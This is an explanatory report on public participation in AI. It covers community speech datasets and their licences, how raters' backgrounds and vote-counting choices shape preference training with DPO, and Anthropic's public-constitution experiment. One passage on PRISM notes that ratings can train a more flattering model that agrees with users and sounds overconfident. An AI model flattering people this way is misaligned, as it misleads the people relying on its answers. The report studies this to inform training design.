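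This arrangement gives workers a claim on income, though TIME calls it de facto ownership. According to the DRK Foundation, a philanthropy, Karya packages the datasets and licenses them to clients such as Google and Microsoft, so Karya's managers decide who may buy them. The managers have turned down work, including four offers of content moderation that would have exposed workers to traumatic material. Workers can decline a task, but there is no sign that they can stop a sale. Some would find it hard to judge a sale, because the villagers TIME met knew little about AI and Karya had explained the job as teaching a computer to speak Kannada.

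When Karya let anyone sign up, the first hundred people to do so were all men from a dominant caste. It now has local charities hand out access codes according to income and diversity requirements, and 58% of its workers are women.

Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher and unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, told TIME that Karya's data typically had an error rate below 1%, and thought the high wages helped. This rate does not show how accurate speech recognisers trained on the data are.

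Karya's largest recent project was Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects with about 48,000 contributors. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) announces that the data will be open sourced. That will help other developers, but few companies will pay for recordings they can download for free, so the contributors can expect little money from resale.

### The large African collections of 2025 and 2026

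Three recent collections of African speech are far larger than earlier volunteer collections. Two come from partners in African Next Voices, a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. The Gates Foundation funds the consortium, and *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) lists it among the projects that Meta has supported. The third, WAXAL, is a collaboration between Google Research and five African organisations (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, *WAXAL*, 2026).

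| Collection | Speech | Languages | Main backers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAXAL | 14,100 hours, 2,340 of them transcribed | 27 | Google Research and five African partners | CC BY 4.0 |
| AfriVoices-KE | 3,005 hours | 5, Kenya | Gates Foundation | CC BY 4.0, after a request form |
| Swivuriso | About 3,000 hours | 7, South Africa | Gates Foundation and Meta, through African Next Voices | CC BY 4.0 |

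WAXAL's African partners led the data collection and kept full ownership of the data. They licensed it under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone, including students and Google's competitors, use it for any purpose, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. As owners, the partners can also license their recordings to others on different terms, but they cannot revoke the CC BY license.

The Kenyan team asks users to fill in a form so that it can track who has the data, and prohibits using it for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation. But the CC BY licence lets anyone with a copy pass it on to people who haven't filled in the form. It is also unclear how far a separate ban can bind people whose licence allows use for any purpose.

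Diack and colleagues give the clearest measurements of how such data affects a speech recogniser. They tested three existing models on WAXAL recordings in 19 languages, fine-tuned each model on other WAXAL recordings in the same language, and tested again. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test recordings. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. It can exceed 100% if the model adds many extra words.

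| Model | Word error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large-v3 (OpenAI) | 122.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3n 2B (Google) | 98.1% | 43.4% |
| MMS-1B (Meta) | 51.2% | 42.3% |

The first MMS-1B figure leaves out two languages that the model did not originally support. The improvement carried over to recordings from other projects. On four languages in Common Voice, the error rate fell from 128% to 68% for Whisper and from 154% to 79% for Gemma. On FLEURS, another outside test, MMS-1B did worse after fine-tuning, but Meta had originally trained it on FLEURS data.

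These are large gains from a very low starting point, but a recogniser that gets four words in ten wrong is still poor. Word error rates somewhat overstate the problem, because they count a small spelling difference as a wrong word. Diack and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate how much of the meaning Gemma's transcripts preserved, and the average was 0.74 out of 1. Native speakers of two of the languages gave broadly similar ratings on 99 examples.

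Results also varied widely by language and model. After fine-tuning, Gemma's error rate on Malagasy was 23%, while Whisper's was 106% because it mostly repeated the same syllables. More Malagasy recordings might not have fixed this, since Gemma learned the language well from the same data. The experiment also did not compare the community's recordings with ones an outside contractor collected, so it measures the value of having the data but not whether community ownership improved the data.

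### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. They are the best-known statement of what Indigenous peoples ask of those who hold their data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the first two principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit collectively from the data and have a real part in governing it. Responsibility means that anyone who works with the data has to show how their use supports the people concerned. Ethics means putting Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing first at every stage, from collection to later reuse.

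The alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles are meant to make data easy to use, and they barely address who gains from it. A university that put well-labelled Māori recordings online under CC0 could satisfy FAIR completely and still leave Māori with no authority over the recordings.

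Under CARE, individual consent is also not enough, because every speaker in a dataset can sign a form without the people as a whole having decided anything. One person interviewed by The Spinoff called individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (New Zealand European) idea and said that knowledge about a family or tribe is inherently collective. Te Hiku combines individual and collective control. It tells contributors that they still own their audio, but as guardian it decides who gets access. The two could conflict if a speaker wanted to give a recording to a company that Te Hiku had refused.

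Communities that want to enforce the principles have to write them into the terms of access to their data, because the principles are not a licence and a company that ignores them does not break a contract.

### Open release or a restricted licence

The argument for open release is that small developers don't have to negotiate for access. Marivate and colleagues note that restricted datasets are hard for many researchers to obtain, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. Others can also build on open data quickly. Within months of WAXAL's release, a separate team with support from CMU Africa had used it to test and adapt speech recognisers in 19 languages for *WaxalNet* (2026).

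Licence restrictions can also make data awkward to combine. *MGhana-ST* (2026) adds English translations to recordings in Ghanaian languages. The translations are under CC BY, but the Ewe recordings come from a collection whose licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. The ban on commercial use would apply equally to a multinational and to a Ghanaian start-up that wanted to sell an Ewe translation app.

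The opposing argument is that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power, money and staff. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational may download the same dataset, but the multinational can combine it with other data and release a product first. Tarkowski (2026) argues in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* that local developers may then find the market taken before they can use their own community's recordings. This is plausible, but it rests mostly on reasoning about unequal resources, and a count of local products that lost out would strengthen it.

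The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed for African language data, is meant to keep the benefits of openness for poorer users. Anyone may use the data if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit before using the data. The data provider chooses the benefit, which might be money, access to computers, training or a part in developing the system. The requirement also forces these users to contact the community.

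So far NOODL has been used for only one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. The contributors chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski finds several weaknesses in it. The licence does not spell out how benefit-sharing should work, and someone has to monitor users and pursue those who don't comply. China is not classed as high-income, so its AI companies owe nothing extra. The South African lab Lelapa AI has written a variant, Esethu, that distinguishes users in Africa from everyone else. In India, SFLC.in's *Draft of Open Data License for Consultation* would instead require all users to contribute back to the community and keep the data from becoming proprietary.

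Enforcement is probably the most serious problem for all these licences. A trained model does not contain a readable list of the recordings it learned from, so a community may never find out that a company used its data. A licence also covers only the dataset it is attached to, so if Te Hiku refuses to share its recordings with a company, the company may still find Māori speech elsewhere. Te Hiku has criticised OpenAI's Whisper over Māori control of data, and *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* lists an article that calls the model a "case study in Colonisation".

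The two camps overlap. Te Hiku built its first recogniser with Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech. Lilian Wanzare led both the NOODL dataset in Dholuo and AfriVoices-KE, which is under CC BY. Okorie is an author of Swivuriso, which is also under CC BY. Funding conditions may partly explain this overlap, because funders of African datasets typically require release under CC0. In an article that Tarkowski cites, Okorie argues that funders should leave more of the choice of licence to the people who make the datasets. Okorie also found in workshops that many language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them.

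### Farmers and a weather start-up

Contributors can influence a product and gain from it while having no rights over their data. *Participatory AI* describes a start-up that sells very local weather forecasts to farmers. Its model uses readings from weather stations in the farmers' fields. The farmers decide where the stations go and maintain them, but the start-up owns the stations and the data.

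Farmers had a say in the product through workshops, where they tried prototypes, and through a local farmer who sits on the company's advisory board. The company's first maps showed rain as a spread of probabilities. These maps were more accurate than the sharp radar images farmers knew but looked worse to them, so the company redesigned them as a compromise. Farmers get better forecasts in return for their readings, and some now send rented harvesters from field to field as the local forecast changes.

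The farmers accepted the start-up's ownership partly because they did not want the data made public. Details of their fields could affect prices and help competitors, so an open licence would have suited them badly. But they depend on the start-up to keep the data private, and they have no ownership rights to protect them if its plans change. The start-up has already found new customers, such as racing teams, who want forecasts for the next three hours, whereas farmers need them 8 to 12 hours ahead. The benefits also go mainly to larger farms, which can afford to collect and analyse data.

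### What contributors receive

Wages are the best-documented benefit, and for most people they are small. Karya had paid workers $3.2 million by the end of 2025 and had 134,565 people on its platform by January 2026. That averages about $24 each, or roughly five hours' work at $5 an hour, though it includes people who signed up and did very little. Two validators profiled in Karya's report earned $1,500 and $3,000. Even small sums can matter. One woman in TIME's account earned $31 for about six hours of reading, roughly what she kept from a month's teaching after paying her bus fares.

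Resale has added little to workers' income so far. When TIME visited in 2023, Karya had distributed $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 workers, an average of about $29 each, and none of the workers the reporter met had received any. Karya's 2025 report gives no figure for royalties.

AfriVoices-KE paid speakers $16 for each hour of recordings that passed its checks. The average speaker supplied about 39 minutes and so earned roughly $10. At that rate, all the recordings in the collection cost about $48,000, not counting the wages of transcribers, checkers and organisers. Most contributors (64%) had been to college or university, and under 3% had stopped at primary school. Some people distrusted the project, objected to giving their ID and phone numbers, or had expected cash as soon as they finished recording.

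There is less evidence that contributors benefit from the technology itself. AfriVoices-KE devoted about 40% of its planned recordings to farming and food, but Kenyan farmers will benefit only if someone builds a service that works in their language. Mahelona and Jones report that Te Hiku already uses its recogniser to speed up the transcription of its native-speaker archive, the task it originally asked the community to help with.

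## Does it matter who rates a language model's answers?

Changing who rates a language model's answers changes how the model behaves after training, but the effect has been modest in experiments so far. The developer's choices about how to combine conflicting ratings and which answers to show raters seem to matter at least as much.

### How a rating changes a model

The older way to turn ratings into behaviour has two steps. Developers train a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then adjust the language model by trial and error until it produces answers that the second model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one step is enough. Their method, known as DPO, needs only a list of prompts, each with an answer that raters preferred (A) and one that they rejected (B). For each pair, training tries to make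 this number smaller:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here π(A) is the probability that the model now gives answer A to the prompt, and π₀(A) is the probability before this training began. The first fraction measures how much more likely A has become, and the second does the same for B. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets β, and a lower value lets the model move further from its original behavior.

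At the start both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and an update doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. Then σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Training makes many small updates in this direction, with larger ones for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Because the model learns what the preferred answers have in common, its answers to new questions change too.

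### What majority voting does to a minority

The formula contains only a winner and a loser, so the developer has to decide what to do when raters disagree. For example, ten raters might compare two replies to someone whose father has just died. Reply A gives practical advice about the coming weeks, and reply B suggests prayer. Six raters prefer A and four prefer B.

If six of ten raters choose A and four choose B, a developer using majority voting records one pair with A as the winner, the same record as if all ten had chosen A. If the same people split the same way over 1,000 questions, the four supply 4,000 of the 10,000 judgments, but the training data contains 1,000 wins for the majority's answers and none for theirs. No example in the data favours B, so the loss keeps falling as the model gives B less often.

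The developer could instead keep all ten judgments, so that six pairs push the model towards A and four push it towards B. According to Rafailov and colleagues' equations, these pushes balance when the odds of A against B are 1.5 (six divided by four) raised to the power 1/β, assuming the model was equally likely to give either reply at the start and gives no others.

| β | Chance of reply A after training | Chance of reply B |
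|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

Keeping every vote therefore preserves the minority's view in the data, but the finished model may still almost never express it. Real training can stop before it reaches this balance, so the figures show a tendency rather than what a particular chatbot will do.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents public data from the first large attempt to find out how raters' backgrounds affect their preferences. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then typed a prompt, saw replies from up to four models and scored each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The organisers asked for some conversations about personal values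 and some about controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree most.

Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and earned £9 an hour. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full pool was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

Kirk and colleagues simulated panels to see whose ratings mattered. They drew a group of raters, found the model that the group scored highest, and checked how well that model suited other people. Small panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US sample, all-male panels made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed panels did. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the whole sample better on average but suited non-white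 people worse.

No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others. The panels chose between finished models, so these results do not show what would happen if a developer trained a model on each group's ratings. PRISM links every score to a profile of the person who gave it, so later researchers can try this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), for example, sets up a comparison between training on ratings from a representative sample of PRISM's raters and training on ratings from all of them.

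PRISM also casts doubt on how well ratings reflect people's priorities. The qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with those they later gave as reasons for choosing an answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred answers that agreed with them and judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. A developer who trains on such ratings may get a more flattering model that few raters would have asked for. One way to avoid this is to ask the public for written principles, though that has its own problems.

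Kirk and colleagues concede that "participation remains thin" in projects like theirs, because people who give feedback do not usually share in the benefits or profits. In Arnstein's terms, raters are consulted at best.

### Training a model on each group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues went further and trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers from a language model on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, with about three people rating each pair.

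All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. For 85% of the answers, the raters did not all agree.

Some disagreements were between demographic or political groups. Men rated answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in them than liberals and white participants did. The figure reported for men, "18% less toxic", is a difference in odds, as tables in the extended version of the paper show. If half of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

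Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven small open models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They made separate versions for each group and trained the versions they compared on the same number of ratings. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

| Version trained on ratings by | Compared with ratings by | Difference in the model's answers |
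|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity 3.4 points lower |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness 5.0 points higher |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness 4.7 points higher |

The differences are in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. They are statistically significant but small, and training on ratings of one trait did not affect the others. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change the models' emotional awareness.

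The table does not show which group's model was better. The scores for emotional awareness came from GPT-4o-mini, whose standard may be closer to that of white liberals than to that of Black or conservative participants. If so, the models trained on Black and conservative ratings would get lower scores even if the people who gave those ratings liked the results. Two human experts scored 50 answers as a check and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but nobody asked the original raters which finished model they preferred.

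### How the developer counts the ratings

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the raters the same and changed the method for combining their toxicity ratings. Suppose six of ten raters give an answer a 2 out of 5 for toxicity and the other four give it a 5. The middle column shows what each method would put into the training data. The last column shows how much toxicity actually fell in the experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

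| Method | Training data from the ten ratings | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | Six 2s and four 5s | 0.242 |
| Average and round | 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 2 or 5 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | Nothing | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. The two methods differed by 8.4 points, more than twice the 3.4-point difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. With majority voting, four people who find an answer highly toxic have no effect on the training data if they are outvoted, whereas averaging at least moves the rating towards theirs.

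The experiment may exaggerate how bad majority voting is. With about three raters for each answer and five possible ratings, ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating, and a vote among ten people might have done better. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as much data, but this cannot be the main reason for the gap, because averaging the ratings, which left only one per answer, did almost as well. Using only unanimous ratings probably did poorly for lack of data, since raters disagreed about most answers.

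The rating scale and the training method also affected the results. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by about 22% more than training on the same ratings converted to yes or no. When the researchers trained for lower toxicity and more emotional awareness at once, DPO worked much better than GRPO, which generates several answers to a prompt and rewards the ones that score above the group's average.

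All seven models were "uncensored" versions, built or altered not to refuse offensive requests, so there was a lot of toxicity to remove. The same change in method might make a smaller difference to a commercial chatbot that already avoids insults. The study also covered only two rich Western countries and had few older or conservative participants.

### Why a group's ratings don't speak for its members

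Photographs of dark skin share features that a skin-lesion classifier has to learn, so it makes sense to collect them by group. Members of a group share opinions much less consistently. Ali and colleagues measured how much members of each group agreed with one another about toxicity, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Women scored 0.38, which means that two women picked at random would often have disagreed about the same answer. Men also scored 0.38, and scores across all groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants.

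Other studies have had similar results. In *PluriHarms* (2026), which had people rate how harmful prompts were, ten of thirteen personal traits predicted the ratings, but together they explained only about 2% of the variation. The figure is low partly because of the study's design, in which most of the variation came from differences between the prompts. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar traits explained only a limited part of the differences between raters.

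However, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of traits explain substantially more than single traits do. Knowing only that a rater is a woman may predict little, while knowing that she is also older, religious and from a rural area may predict more. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a rater's identity seems to have the strongest effect when the content concerns that identity, as when gay people rate homophobic remarks. The gap between men and women in the German and American study may therefore be larger than it would be for questions about cooking or tax.

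Recruiting raters from many groups is worthwhile, since the all-white panels in PRISM made choices that suited other people less well. But ten women cannot represent women in general, and a developer who stores only each group's average loses most of the disagreement. It is safer to have many people rate the same answer and keep each person's rating. Filling committee seats by demographic group calls for the same caution, because a few members cannot represent a whole group.

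### When all the answers on offer are alike

Even a diverse group of raters can choose only between the answers it sees. If both replies to the bereaved person had given practical advice, the choices of the four raters who wanted a mention of prayer would not have shown that preference. Work at Meta suggests that this happens often. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared what people want from language models with what the models produce in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

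The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent different values. Some sets contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, and others contrasted security with self-expression.

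In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, and in English nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. They matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security.

This matters for training because developers usually generate the answers that raters compare by running a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The resulting answers differ in wording but mostly express the same values. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that stressed security.

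Zhang and colleagues propose a simple remedy called negatively correlated sampling, which makes a set that already contains one kind of answer less likely to include another of the same kind. They did this by asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer from 30% to 53%.

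They then tested whether more varied answers help a model learn a rater's values. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always chose the answer closer to one value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model or the original expressed the value better. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, the trained models won about half the time, no better than chance. This was true even of PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models. With the more varied answers from a single model, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

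The result shows that fine-tuning cannot teach a model a preference that raters could not express by choosing among the available answers. Real people would not necessarily be happier with the trained models, because a model told to favour one value every time chose the answers in this experiment, and human raters are less consistent.

People did make the choices in Community Alignment, the dataset Meta built with the new method. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, reports almost 200,000 comparisons. The final version reports 233,319, made by 3,603 people, who are separate from the 15,000 in the survey. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and HH, an older dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

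| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) number of comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

Meta paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Raters also explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether a group split six to four or agreed completely, and can test other ways of counting the votes. PRISM doesn't allow this because each person wrote their own prompts. In the full set of 3,603 raters, not every country's sample matches its population, and only a subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

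### Preferences written from survey answers

Paying thousands of raters in every country would be expensive. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this cost in *PLURAL* by using answers that people had already given to social scientists in the Integrated Values Survey, which covered 156,658 people in 92 countries between 2017 and 2022. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match that country's population on sex, age and education.

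For each respondent, a language model received a short personal profile and the person's answers to a group of related questions, such as how much family, work and leisure mattered to them. It then wrote a dilemma that someone might bring to a chatbot, a reply that the respondent would probably prefer and one that they would probably reject. Repeating this produced about 500,000 synthetic preferences in the format DPO needs.

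Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared each version's answers to 900 dilemmas with that country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of national cultures. All five versions had a lower average error than the original model, with reductions ranging from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the original model where the user lived reduced the error by at most 6.3%. Training on Community Alignment, which covers only two of the five countries, helped somewhat in India but not in Brazil.

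The real survey answers seem to have helped. In a comparison for India, synthetic preferences based on invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while the same number of synthetic preferences based on survey respondents reduced it by 18.1%. This fits a warning from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which told models to rate texts as a member of a given group would. The models' ratings shifted in the direction that the group actually differed from the average for only 5 of 11 groups.

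But the trained models still resembled one another much more than the countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. A simpler kind of fine-tuning, which just trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, preserved 30%, so DPO itself seems to flatten some of the differences. GLOBE is also an imperfect yardstick because its scores come from surveys of middle managers.

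People from three of the countries then compared answers from the new models and the original model, without knowing which was which, and picked the one more typical of values commonly held in their country. They were more likely to pick the new model's answer in India (72%) and Japan (71%), but in Brazil the result (58%) was not clearly different from chance. The researchers chose the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the difference in ordinary use would be smaller. Someone can also recognise an answer as typically Indian without wanting a chatbot to give it.

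It is doubtful whether any of this counts as participation. The survey respondents were more representative of their countries than most paid raters are, and their answers changed how the models behave. But they answered questions about their lives and took no part in any decision about an AI system. They never saw the dilemmas or replies that a language model wrote on their behalf, so they could not correct a reply that misrepresented them.

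The lack of contact with respondents matters most for contested values. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the method produces training examples that defend that view. Agarwal and colleagues chose to keep such answers and let others decide how to use them. Nobody asked respondents what a chatbot should tell their daughters, and their answers might have differed from their own beliefs.

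According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), models are doing a growing share of the work of judging answers, so developers are likely to face this problem more often. Synthetic preferences could still support participation if people from each country reviewed a sample before training and could have examples changed or removed. PLURAL's 176 human evaluators couldn't do this because they saw only answers from models the researchers had already trained.

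## Can the public write the rules a language model is trained on?

Members of the public can write rules for training a language model. In a controlled experiment, the AI company Anthropic found that a model trained on such rules behaved slightly differently, but the researchers chose which of the public's statements became rules. In a later project, OpenAI asked people to judge chatbot answers and then decided which of their preferences to write into its rulebook.

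Unlike raters, people who write rules can ask for something that none of the available answers contains. Outsiders can also read a rule, argue about it and check a year later whether it is still there.

### How a model learns from written rules

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training a model on a written set of rules called a constitution. The developer first gives the model prompts likely to provoke harmful answers. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a principle from the constitution, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.

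Next, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model picks one by following a principle such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". These choices replace the raters' choices used in ordinary preference training.

Suppose someone asks whether the moon landing was faked, and the judging model has to choose between two answers. One sets out the evidence that the landing was real, and the other politely declines to take a side. The judging model would probably pick the first under a principle about objectivity, but it might pick the second under a principle about never sounding condescending. Over thousands of such choices, the constitution shifts how the trained model handles questions that nobody wrote a rule about.

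A constitution is only one influence on the finished model. In Anthropic's experiment with public rules, the company still used preference data from human raters to train the model to be helpful, and used the constitution only in the training meant to make it harmless. The company also chose the prompts, as well as the text the model had learned from earlier.

### Who wrote the public's constitution

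Anthropic tested this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but could not match the sample on race because they relied on the recruiting company's demographic data (Huang, Liao et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. At the time, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. Those people could still encounter a chatbot when they contacted a bank or a benefits office.

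Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Polis has no reply button, so people could respond to a statement only by voting on it or writing another.

The researchers started with 21 example statements they had written, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. In pilots without examples, confused participants had often made off-topic suggestions. Huang and colleagues think the examples had little effect on the result, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

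Moderators then cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, irrelevant suggestions and statements too badly phrased to understand, and reworded some others so they could be kept. Some of these decisions affected what the public could ask for. The moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. Current models can send emails and operate other software, so the same suggestion would now be relevant.

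### Group-aware consensus

Software placed participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and found two clusters. Huang and colleagues give their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to 1,094, although they report only 1,002 participants. The researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus, which favours statements that people in every group support. A simple vote count could have let the larger group decide every rule.

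For each statement s, the score is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for the other group:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A score of 1 means everyone in both groups agrees with the statement, and 0 means nobody in at least one group does. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. The statements in this table are invented, and group A is twice the size of group B, roughly as in the experiment.

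| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Score | Enters the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 77% | 0.38 | No |
| 86% | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |

The first statement would easily win an ordinary vote, but it fails because most of the smaller group does not support it. The third fails even though four in five people in each group agree with it. If support is equal in both groups, it has to reach 85% in each. If one group agrees unanimously, the other has to reach 72.3%. Choosing "pass" does not count as agreement, so people who are unsure also lower the score.

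The measure protects only minorities that are large and distinct enough to form a cluster. Suppose 5% of each of two groups are blind people who object to a rule that suits everyone else. The rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and passes comfortably. The cut-off also becomes harder to reach with more groups. Three equally supportive groups would each need about 90% agreement.

### How votes became principles

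The cut-off of 0.723 was set to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not by a theory of how much agreement a rule should have. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be comparable and worried that their training method might fail on a constitution of a very different length. One alternative they considered was to keep every statement and give the popular ones more weight in training.

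Three researchers also merged similar statements by hand so that no idea would count twice. Anthropic's constitution, which had not gone through this process, used the word "harmless" six times. The team then rewrote each statement as an instruction, changing the wording as little as they could. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They published the votes and the code so that others could check their choices or make different ones.

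### What the public asked for

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, with principles such as "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible". They also asked for answers that are easy to understand and for a model that adapts to people with disabilities. Over half of their principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour. Anthropic had drawn on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's principles mostly came from the participants.

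Participants agreed with one another more than one might expect. Huang and colleagues scored each statement from 0, when everyone voted the same way, to 1, when votes split evenly. The median score was 0.25, equivalent to a split of about 88% to 12% if nobody passes.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the form of the statements. Few people would vote against a friendly chatbot or an objective one, but the two principles conflict when someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. Participants voted on each statement separately, and the researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between principles will require much more human input.

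### How the model changed

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the data and the training settings the same. Because they trained only one model on each constitution, it is harder to rule out chance differences between training runs.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
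| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which work like chess ratings. Raters talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The models did not differ clearly in helpfulness. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is barely statistically significant and means people would choose the model trained on Anthropic's rules about 53% of the time.

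It is not completely clear what that gap measures. Huang and colleagues call it "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table, and then interpret it as showing that people found Anthropic's version slightly more helpful. They treat the higher score as the better one, so the gap most likely shows a small advantage for the company's rules.

The public's rules had a clearer advantage on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the information provided. For example, a question might mention a wheelchair user and someone who can walk, say nothing about their abilities, and ask which of them is bad at their job. A biased model follows the stereotype and picks the wheelchair user. The model trained on the public's constitution had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions tested. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits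 the public's principle about accessibility. But a model can also do well on such questions by declining to choose, so part of the improvement may come from caution.

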